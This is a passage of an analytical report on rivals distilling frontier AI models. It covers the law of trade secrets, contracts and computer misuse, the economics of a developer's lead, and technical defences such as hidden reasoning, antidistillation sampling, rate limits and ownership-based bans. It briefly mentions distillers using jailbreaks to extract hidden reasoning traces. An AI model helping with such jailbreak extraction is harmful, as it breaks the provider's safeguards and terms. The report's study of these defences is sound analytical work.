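Mass querying may be improper even when each query is harmless. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court estimated that a person would have needed thousands of hours to do the same. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court held in 2020 that the public availability of each quote did not by itself make the collection lawful, because the defendants might have taken a large enough part of the secret database behind the quotes. In a later appeal, quoted in Kilpatrick's *Gen AI*, the court compared the bot's deceptive collection to the conduct of photographers in an older case, who flew over an unfinished chemical plant to learn its owner's secret process.

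*Compulife* helps a developer argue that a rival used improper means, but it helps much less in identifying the secret. Each insurance quote came from the database, so someone who collected enough of them had copied part of the secret. A million answers from Claude contain none of Claude's weights, and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. Carlini and colleagues' recovery of one layer of an OpenAI model through its API is much closer to *Compulife*, because they obtained some of the secret weights.

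Developers could argue that the secret is the model's ability as a whole. Beck Reed Riden's essay quotes one version of this theory, in which the secret is everything the model learned at a cost of billions of dollars and the owner has released only through controlled access. No court has accepted the theory, and a recent Seventh Circuit ruling on software weighs against it. According to JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, the appeals court quoted the lower court, which had compared the plaintiff to someone who says a thief took a secret apple pie recipe but never identifies the recipe. A developer who complained only that a rival's model now codes as well as its own would have the same problem.

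Hidden reasoning traces would support a stronger trade secret claim, because a distiller that used a jailbreak to get them would have taken specific text that ordinary customers never receive. Sokhansanj agrees that this would change the analysis. Whether trade secret law applies could therefore depend on whether Chinese developers obtain such text, which is the point of disagreement with Lambert.

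Trade secret theft is much easier to prove when someone copies documents than when someone distills a model, as Linwei Ding's case shows. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors could show the jury the documents and trace how Ding had copied them, whereas a developer complaining of distillation could show only the questions a customer asked and the answers the developer sold in return.

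Know-how that leaves with employees is harder to protect than documents. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies increasingly bring trade secret suits against competitors and former staff, partly because other legal protection is weak. In June 2026, however, a judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of taking its secrets by hiring xAI employees. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

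### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Breaking a website's terms usually does not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police officer who searched a licence plate database in return for money had not violated it, because his job gave him access to the database and only his purpose was improper.

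A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers is in much the same position as Van Buren. A company that gives a false name is harder to classify. The provider's system gave it access, but the provider might have refused had it known who the company was. The Supreme Court left open whether a limit set only by a contract or policy can make access unauthorised, or whether the limit has to be a technical barrier.

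The claim becomes much stronger if the company returns under new names after the provider bans it. Variant notes that courts in scraping cases have accepted that returning to a login-protected service after losing permission is unauthorised access, even through a new account. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details to get records from a public state website. If Anthropic can show that the same people controlled the banned accounts and their replacements, it has good evidence against them.

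To win a civil suit, a provider must also prove a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about what counts. Some require harm to the computer system itself, which ordinary requests don't cause. Others also count the cost of investigating the intrusion and improving security. Under this broader reading, the staff time spent investigating 24,000 accounts would easily exceed $5,000.

The outcome under both contract and computer misuse law depends on how the distiller got its answers.

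| How the distiller got the answers | Contract claim | Computer misuse claim |
|---|---|---|
| Account in its real name | Breach of the ban on training rivals, which copyright law may preempt | Very weak |
| Account in a false name, never banned | Breach of the access rules too, but the provider must show a loss | Uncertain |
| New false accounts after a ban | The same, with clearer evidence of deceit | Strong, if the provider proves a large enough loss |
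| Purchase from a reseller | Good against the reseller, doubtful against the distiller | Mostly against the reseller, unless the distiller directed it |
| Answers that other people posted online | Probably none | Probably none |

### Lawsuits so far

In an early test case, OpenEvidence, a US company that makes an AI tool for doctors, sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, on 26 February 2025. It accused Pathway of trade secret misappropriation and breach of contract for extracting information from its system through queries, according to Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025). This may be the recent suit that Sokhansanj mentions without naming. According to Sokhansanj, that suit included a trade secret claim based on jailbreaking, which observers thought highly questionable, and the parties settled before the court considered the merits.

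As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a frontier developer had sued anyone over distillation. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*) but is not known to have sued.

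Collecting money from a Chinese company is difficult, which may be reason enough not to sue. A suit would also probably force the developer to disclose how it detects distillation, and a court could rule that training on a rival's answers is legal. Developers may gain more from keeping the threat of a lawsuit than from risking such a ruling, at least against American start-ups, which would have to obey a court's judgment.

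### Fair use and the charge of inconsistency

Critics accuse US developers of a double standard because they defend training on other people's work but object when rivals train on theirs. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) makes the same complaint about the US government. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers. It called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and argued that requiring developers to license everything would make it impossible to train AI models. About a week later, the NSA, CISA and FBI condemned Chinese companies for training on the outputs of American models.

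Court rulings on training data partly support the developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Lichtenberg. Days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but warned that training could often be illegal if the resulting model flooded the market with competing works. Ross also cited the Justice Department's statement in its appeal. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and won.

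The developers' best reply is that fair use excuses copying but not fraud, so a company can object to false accounts and evaded bans without claiming any right in its model's answers. *Bartz* supports this distinction, because Anthropic was allowed to train on books but had to pay for how it obtained many of them. By the same reasoning, a rival may train on answers it obtained honestly but may not lie to get them.

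That reply is sound, but it doesn't justify calling the training itself theft, or forbidding honest customers to train competing models. An argument Anthropic made in court also weakens its position. When Reddit sued it for scraping the site in breach of the user agreement, Anthropic argued that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims, the same argument a distiller would use against Anthropic's terms. A federal court rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court. Variant's account suggests the loss could help Anthropic if it ever sues a distiller, because the court let Reddit's claims stand where they rested on evaded safeguards and misrepresentation rather than on copying alone.

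Developers could also argue that the two kinds of training affect the market differently, because a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot doesn't replace most of the books it learned from. But publishers argue that chatbots do take their readers. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), from the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, treats the Ross ruling as a warning to AI developers. A developer that cited the ruling against a distiller would be helping the authors and publishers who are suing that developer.

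Objecting to fraud also does not help against companies that train on a distilled model's answers. A US start-up that trains on Kimi's answers does not open a false account or accept Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic would have almost no claim against it even if Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers. Variant therefore expects the leading US developers to ask Washington to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models on national security grounds.

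## What a technical lead is worth when others can copy it

US law gives a developer few rights in its model's answers, so the return on its research depends mostly on how much it can earn before rivals offer something as good.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in a 1962 essay on how markets pay for invention. Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reproduce, so once an inventor reveals it, others can use it without sharing the cost. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow concluded that private companies would fund too little research. But an inventor who profits by keeping knowledge exclusive also stops others from using it.

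A company that sells access to a model is better placed than an inventor who has only an idea, because its customers can judge the model's answers without seeing the weights or learning how the company trained them. But each answer could also be used to train another model, and the company charges the same price whether the customer wants to fix a program or build a competing model.

### An invented example

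Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a new model, including failed experiments, and sells it for 12 months. After paying to run the model for its customers, it earns $500 million a month while no rival has anything as good, and $100 million a month afterwards. These numbers are invented. With a lead of L months:

Income in millions of dollars = 500L + 100(12 − L)

With a seven-month lead, the developer earns $3.5 billion before a rival matches its model and $0.5 billion afterward. The total of $4.0 billion exceeds the project's $3.0 billion cost by $1.0 billion. If copying cuts the lead to four months, income falls to $2.8 billion and the developer loses $200 million. Each additional month of lead adds $400 million, and the project breaks even at four and a half months, so a developer that expected a four-month lead would not start it.

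That result depends heavily on the assumption that four-fifths of the income disappears when a rival catches up. The table shows what happens if more customers stay.

| Monthly income after a match | Profit with a seven-month lead | Profit with a four-month lead | Lead needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.0 billion | −$0.2 billion | 4.5 months |
| $200 million | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion | 2 months |
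| $300 million | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | None |

Losing three months of lead costs the developer between $600 million and $1.2 billion in every row, but it turns a profit into a loss only in the first row. In that row, the developer would still break even on a four-month lead if it kept $125 million a month instead of $100 million.

The example also assumes that the developer releases only one model, but the leading companies now release new ones every few weeks or months. If the developer released a better model every four months, and rivals always took four months to match it, its best model would never have an equal on the market. The developer would earn $500 million every month and make a profit if each model cost less than $2 billion. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI companies' valuations, that any single model soon becomes a commodity but a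 company that keeps producing better ones does not.

### What customers pay and whether they stay

List prices have not suddenly collapsed when a rival caught up. Anthropic still charges $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, although Kimi K3 beat it on most of Moonshot's tests. However, a leader's next model can devalue its last one as much as a rival's can. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 costs only $20, so few customers have much reason to pay $25 for Opus 4.8.

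Customers pay a large premium for the best models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost four times as much per output token as Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 5.5. Price per token differs from price per task, though, and GLM-5.4 costs more per task than the stronger GPT-6.2 Sol.

The price of any given level of AI ability falls quickly. Nicolas cites estimates that it falls tenfold a year, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and about thirteenfold, from Epoch AI. At the tenfold rate, the price drops by 54% in four months and 74% in seven. Copying can explain only part of this, because better chips and software lower costs whether or not anyone copies. The price of GPT-3-level performance fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between 2021 and 2024, before OpenAI voiced its suspicions about DeepSeek.

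It is unclear how much of the world's AI use has moved to Chinese models. Fedasiuk writes that China's open models now account for most global AI workloads, but his only linked source is an item on OpenTools, a website about AI tools. Companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines don't have to report their use, so any worldwide share is an estimate. A service that passes requests to many models can count its own traffic, but its customers like to compare models and may not be typical of AI users overall.

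Even if Chinese models handled most tokens, they could account for only a small share of spending. If they handled 60% of tokens at, say, $2 per million, and American models handled the rest at $20 per million, Chinese models would account for about 13% of spending.

Cheap models can still reduce a leader's income without taking many of its customers. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A large customer that could plausibly switch may get an unpublished discount.

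Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. Michael Mignano, an investor at USV, said in Newcomer's *Soaring costs prompt fresh interest* (2026) that people had spent two years choosing frontier models with little regard for cost, but that chief executives were now thinking about it. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, expects open models to challenge closed ones much as Linux displaced the Solaris operating system. Lorica admits a bias towards open source, but reasonably argues that a lead of about four months matters less when a cheaper model can already do the job. For customers with easy tasks, a rival's model may be good enough long before it matches the leader's test scores.

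The financial data company PitchBook is more confident that customers will stay. Its *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months but expects switching costs to last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, which it credits with 54% of the enterprise coding market. Customers have built the tool into the systems they use to test and release software, and into their compliance procedures, so changing models would mean redoing some of that work.

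Two facts in Patience's newsletter suggest that those switching costs may do less to keep customers than they seem to. Google has launched an agent that chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost, so its customers can change models without doing anything. Patience also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers. Customers that large can afford the engineering work needed to switch, and would save the most by switching.

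### Revenue while rivals were copying

The revenue of the companies that complain about copying has so far grown faster than almost anyone predicted, which suggests that copying does not quickly destroy a leader's income. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

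Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and companies don't all count it the same way. According to Patience, OpenAI's figure was closer to $50 billion than the $70 billion that news outlets had reported, so Todd's total may be too high for July. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $67 billion, so the two companies together were well past $100 billion by the autumn, even with the lower figure for OpenAI.

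More detail is available for Anthropic, which filed a prospectus in October for its stock market listing. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the filing, gives these figures:

| | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $376 million | $11.6 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure cost per dollar of revenue | $2.51 | $0.48 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters shown. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign took place in the same quarter.

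Any harm from copying would come only after the copier had trained and released a model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. The timing is consistent with harm from copying, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other explanations: OpenAI's Astra was impressive, people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, and Fable had problems with data retention. On that reading, growth slowed because of an American rival at the frontier and Anthropic's own mistakes.

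Anthropic may still have lost revenue to cheap rivals. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and nobody knows whether it would have been 18 times without them. One profitable quarter is also a short record. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, and Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter implies that this cost rose again, to almost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Still, the accounts are evidence against the strong claim that copying already prevents a leader from earning back its costs.

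### What copying cheapens and what it leaves alone

The leading AI companies have kept growing partly because they sell more than their models' abilities. Distillation helps a rival copy only the abilities it knows to ask about, and only from a model that is already on sale.

Interconnected, a blog whose author recently visited most of China's leading AI laboratories, describes distillation as a shortcut to data. It says independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot use distillation because they have no other business to supply useful data, and because China lacks the kind of firms that sell expert-written data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers inside large technology companies reportedly need it less. The author expects losing the shortcut to be a temporary setback, since selling data is an easy business to enter once there is demand. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, if correct,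 would weaken part of this argument, because it would mean that a company with plenty of its own data still went to the trouble of getting Claude's answers covertly.

A rival can't distil a model it has no access to, and developers can use their unreleased models to help build the next ones. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI. If the plan works, Anthropic could stay ahead even of rivals that copied everything it sold.

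Distilling a model also doesn't give a rival the computing power to run it. Anthropic has committed about $800 billion to computing, according to Parekh, including about $161 billion for five-year leases of systems built on Google's chips. A rival with an equally good model still needs chips to serve customers on the same scale. But such large commitments make Anthropic more vulnerable to falling prices, because it has to pay for the computing whatever its customers pay.

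A strong model may earn little without customers, as Meta's experience shows. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Patience places at the frontier alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it, and Patience writes that the company makes no money directly from it. A rival that distilled Claude perfectly would still have to find customers and build products for them, and it would lack the staff who know why Claude's training worked.

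### Whether copying discourages research

Wildeford and Bearman argue that copying puts American developers at an unfair disadvantage. These developers have to recover billions of dollars in training costs from their customers, while a rival that saves on development can charge very little or give its model away. Wildeford and Bearman also worry that a company that pays for safeguards may lose business to one that copies a model's abilities without them. Some developers also judge a release by how much risk it adds to what is already available, so a less safe Chinese model could make a riskier American release look acceptable.

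The price argument is weaker because a follower also has costs to recover. Moonshot still had to train and serve a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, however much it took from Claude. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) notes that closed models can make more money by charging for each query, while developers of open models have a harder time earning anything. Arrow's problem is severe for a company that publishes its weights, since others can sell the same model as soon as they download it, unless a licence like Moonshot's restricts them. A follower can undercut the leaders for years only if investors, a government or a parent company will cover its losses.

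Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fear from open models. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he argues that open models widen the market by introducing more people to AI, and that many of them will later pay for closed services because they are more convenient, more reliable and perform better. He accepts that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy, but wants American businesses to remain free to use Chinese models.

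The investor Bill Gurley makes a related argument in a *Washington Post* article excerpted in OODA Loop's *Open models for AI were inevitable*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on extraordinary profit margins, and Gurley thinks Washington should welcome free models as ordinary competition for those margins.

Everyone in this argument has money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people use AI. Gurley told Newcomer that anyone who isn't selling models wants customers to spread their spending around. On the other side, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

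In the invented example, the market would have to be 43% larger for a four-month lead to earn as much as a seven-month lead. For Huang's claim to hold for OpenAI and Anthropic, open models would have to bring in new paying customers on roughly that scale. Sales records might provide evidence of this if many customers started with an open model and later moved to a closed one.

Arrow's essay gives advocates of competition some support. A monopolist gains less from an invention than a company in a competitive market would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. But this assumes that the inventor can charge others for using the invention, and copying makes that harder.

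Showing that copying weakens the incentive to invest would require evidence that some developer cancelled or shrank a project because it expected rivals to copy the result. The public evidence suggests that investment has continued despite copying. Anthropic described the distillation campaigns in February 2026. It raised $110.8 billion in new financing in the first half of that year, most of it after the disclosure or shortly before. Investors have since talked of valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, but they did so as its growth slowed, for reasons that may have little to do with copying.

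Better evidence would be a model's monthly income before and after a rival matched it, with American and Chinese rivals counted separately, but only the developers have those figures. If Anthropic lost far less income when Kimi matched its model than when GPT did, copying would be a minor threat to its research budget.

Defenders of cheap models who want to defend covert distillation, and not just open weights, would also need to show that prices would be noticeably higher without it. Fedasiuk expects that stopping covert distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it, and American companies also release open models. Meta, for example, published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, three days after releasing Muse Wonder. If companies would publish good models anyway, users would lose little from a crackdown on false accounts.

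Both arguments therefore depend on distillation saving followers a lot of time. If it saves them one month, it costs the leader in the example $400 million and gives users a cheap equivalent one month sooner. If it saves them a year, it could wipe out the leader's whole return, and users would gain a great deal until the leader stopped investing. The evidence on lags suggests the saving is between one month and a year, probably closer to one month.

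For now, rapid progress protects the leaders, because they replace their models before copying has done much damage. If progress slowed, followers would catch up and stay level, and leaders would have to recover the cost of each new model over a longer period while competing with equally good ones. A developer might then keep its best model for its own use, where no rival could query it. That would protect its lead but leave its customers with a weaker model.

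## Output protections, access limits and know-your-customer checks

A developer that keeps its best model private gives outsiders no answers to copy, but it gives up the income from selling access. If it sells access, it can make the answers less useful for training, limit how many each customer gets, or check who its customers are. Most of the public experiments test changes to the answers. Their results depend heavily on how many requests a copier can make, which access limits and customer checks control.

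### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces make especially good training data, so several providers hide or shorten them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. A 2026 source code leak revealed two more measures in Claude Code. One summarises the model's reasoning between the steps of a task. The other secretly adds descriptions of invented tools to a session, which presumably spoils the session record as training data.

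*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested a more extreme version, in which customers see only the final answer. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The student, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, including 3,000 maths problems and 3,000 programming tasks. Jiang tried nine versions of protection, using four methods, some at several strengths. The table shows the strongest version of each method, with scores in per cent on MATH-500 and a programming test. The last column gives the teacher's own maths score with the protection on, as a measure of the quality an honest customer would get.

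| Protection | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Another model freely rewords the answers | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers stop after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that greatly lowered the student model's maths score, from 67.8% to 31.4%. It didn't lower the programming score, perhaps because code itself shows how to solve the problem.

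However, the student had already scored 68.4% on maths before distillation. Ordinary distillation didn't improve that score, so there was no gain for a protection to remove, and the small differences in the maths column don't show that rewording or wrong answers are useless as protections. The teacher may have added so little because the two models come from the same family and share much of their pretraining. Jiang warns that protections may work better when the models come from different families. The 31.4% result shows that training on bare answers can damage a student, but not how much hiding a much better teacher's reasoning would hold a student back.

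The teacher's fall to 12.6% is also odd. The teacher wrote out each solution in full before a program cut it down to the final answer, so most of the correct answers should have survived. Either the program often extracted the wrong part of the solution, or the scoring did not recognise bare answers. If the program extracted the wrong part, the student also trained on many wrong answers, and the 31.4% exaggerates the effect of hiding reasoning.

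In the experiment by Boizard and colleagues, traces added 21 points to the largest student's score on open-ended maths. That gain is a better guide to how much hidden traces would help a copier.

Hiding reasoning traces harms honest customers much less than one would expect from Jiang's figures, because the model still reasons in full and can still explain its answer. Customers mainly lose a way to find out where the model went wrong. But hiding traces gives only limited protection, since several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1's release even though OpenAI had hidden that model's reasoning.

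### Sampling that spoils answers for training

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but make it harder to learn from. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the copier's student. Before the teacher generates each token, the system estimates which choices would make the stand-in worse if it trained on them, and makes those choices more likely by an adjustable amount. In tests on school maths problems, this lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

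Those tests assumed that the copier asks each question exactly once. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about any such protection means little unless it specifies three things about the copier:

- the query budget Q, the total number of requests it can make
- the data budget D, the number of different questions it has
- the interface, meaning which features the provider's API offers and what it returns

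They kept D at 5,231 questions and varied Q from D to 4D. When Q was at least 2D, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. The same protection therefore reduced the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few per cent, depending on Q, which the earlier tests had not stated. Changing one feature of the API also changed the result.

The larger budget is realistic because a million extra answers would cost a frontier developer only about $400,000 at the top list price. A provider also can't easily rule it out by limiting requests, because the protection makes the teacher less accurate and honest customers have to ask again more often. Libon and colleagues estimated how many requests an honest customer would need per correct answer and gave the copier the same number. At the stronger settings, the copier's student then recovered nearly all of its accuracy.

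Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, try to avoid this cost to honest customers by leaving the model unchanged and controlling only its random numbers. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. Under their method, the provider sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts how many requests each account has made in each group. It then computes the starting point, or seed, for the random numbers:

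Seed = secret function of (group, number of requests this account has made in that group)

A customer with one account gets a new seed every time, so the answers are as good and as varied as before. But if someone uses a thousand accounts to ask about the same topic, the first question from each account gets the same seed and a very similar answer. Anyone who spreads requests over many accounts to copy the model therefore pays for a thousand answers and learns little more than they would from one.

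The paper also derives bounds on how much worse a student may do on new questions than on its training data. With K accounts making T requests each, the main term shrinks in proportion to:

Ordinary sampling: 1/√(KT)

Lossless sampling: 1/√(NT)

Here N is the number of groups that the copier's requests fall into. If requests from 1,000 accounts fall into only 10 groups, the term is √(1,000/10) = 10 times as large as with ordinary sampling. If they fall into 1,000 groups, the advantage disappears.

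Diao and colleagues tested the method with a large Qwen3.5 model as teacher. They wrote each question in ten ways. To imitate a provider that sorts requests imperfectly, they had questions in the same group share a seed 70% of the time. The table gives the percentage of problems each student solved.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Lossless sampling | Share of gain kept |
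|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

All five students still gained a lot from the teacher. In a separate test with image models, a standard measure of error rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when the provider sorted every request correctly and fully shared the random numbers. It rose only to 9.2 when sorting accuracy and the degree of sharing were both 70%.

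The method is suited to countering a campaign that sends many versions of the same question, which is close to the pattern Anthropic describes. Diao and colleagues expect it to work less well against a copier that wants a broad range of skills, because the copier's requests fall into more groups. Honest organisations that use many accounts for similar requests, such as large academic evaluation projects, would get less varied samples. The researchers recommend giving them separate access without the protection.

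### Training a model to teach badly

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, change the teacher itself. They give it further reinforcement learning with the following objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

Objective = average, over answers y written by the teacher, of R(y) − β D₁(y) + η D₂(y)

R(y) is the score for solving the task. D₁ measures how far the teacher has moved from its original version, and D₂ measures how far the teacher is from a small stand-in for the student. When η is positive, training rewards the teacher for being unlike the student, which makes it harder to learn from. A negative η makes the teacher easier to learn from, which a company could use when distilling its own models.

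Both directions worked. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters solved 41.3% of a set of maths problems before distillation, 52.3% after learning from the easier teacher and 16.5% after learning from the harder one. The harder teacher itself scored 64.9%, slightly above its original 63.9%. Some of the damaged students reached a correct answer, kept checking it and then changed it to a wrong one. When given the same opening text, the teachers kept the correct answer 89–95% of the time.

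These are the largest effects in any of the four papers, but the main tests gave the student the teacher's full probabilities. Customers of a closed model can't buy those, so the results are more relevant to protecting models whose weights are public. The extra training may also make the model worse for honest users in subjects it didn't cover. After training only on maths, the harder version of Qwen3-8B scored 48.2% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.5% for the original. The Gemma teacher showed no such loss on that test. A provider of a general-purpose model would have to check a very wide range of tasks before relying on this method.

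None of these experiments tested a student model that then underwent extensive reinforcement learning of its own, as a Chinese frontier developer's model would, so they don't show how much of the damage would last.

### Altered answers for suspected accounts

Giving every user wrong answers would ruin a product, so a provider would want to give them only to accounts it suspects of distillation. Diao and colleagues describe earlier systems that watch an account's requests and begin altering the output once the pattern looks suspicious. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it did not describe the safeguards.

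Jiang's results suggest that a modest share of wrong answers does little harm in maths and programming. It did more harm in open-ended conversation, which Jiang had a model grade out of 10. The student scored 8.04 before training, 8.20 after ordinary distillation and 7.84 when 5% of the teacher's answers were deliberately wrong, so the wrong answers more than cancelled the gain. However, the grader was the same model as the untrained student, and differences this small may be noise.

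The harder problem is choosing which accounts should receive false answers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers. Its system catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags only one honest account in a thousand. It would then flag 22,500 copiers and almost 10,000 honest customers, so about three in ten of the people receiving false answers would have done nothing wrong. An honest customer banned by mistake can at least appeal, but one who gets a subtly wrong calculation may build something on it. So withholding detail from a suspected account, or asking its owner for identification, seems better than giving false answers.

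### Watermarks as a deterrent

A statistical watermark can help show that a rival copied a model, but it doesn't reduce what the student model learns. Research reviewed by Diao and colleagues found that a test can detect the watermark in a student even when only a small part of its training data carried it. For honest users, most watermarks only slightly change the model's choice of words, which matters much less than wrong or missing answers.

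A watermark adds most where copying already carries a penalty. A provider could use a watermark match to support a contract claim or a request for sanctions, and a follower that expects to be caught may decide not to copy. But the provider gets this evidence only after the follower has trained its model, and a company beyond the reach of US courts may not care about being caught.

### Limits on volume, region and release

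A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. On its own it mainly changes how many accounts a copier needs:

Accounts needed = requests per day ÷ daily limit per account

A limit of 10 exchanges a day per account would have forced the Alibaba campaign, which ran 640,000 exchanges a day, to use 64,000 accounts instead of almost 25,000. It would also have made Claude useless to most programmers. A rate limit can stop a copier with a few accounts, but its effect on a large campaign depends on how hard it is to open more accounts.

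Regional bans, such as Anthropic's on China, are one such barrier. OpenAI also blocked access from China in the summer of 2024. A ban based on location alone does not cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The *Financial Times* found a growing number of these in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic therefore changed its rule in September 2025 to cover ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled from places where Anthropic doesn't offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. That includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited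 sales this way.

Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 48% of the London firm, just under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate ownership through such chains, but its broader test of control seems to cover this case.

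The rule gives Anthropic clear grounds to close an account but doesn't reveal who is behind it. The Alibaba campaign began more than seven months after the rule took effect.

In a staged release, a company first offers a new model only to selected customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI restricts its most advanced cybersecurity models to approved accounts. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required their users to log in with a hardware passkey, a small physical device, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Both companies adopted these measures against hacking, but the measures also make copying harder to hide, because far fewer accounts have access. A login that needs a physical device is also harder to share.

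A developer loses sales while it limits a release to a few customers. Delay alone doesn't lengthen its commercial lead, because it postpones income from ordinary customers by as much as it postpones copying. Staged release makes more sense commercially if a few approved customers will pay well, or if the developer uses the extra months to build the next model. Keeping the model entirely internal prevents distillation by outsiders, but not the theft of weights or know-how.

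### How a know-your-customer check works

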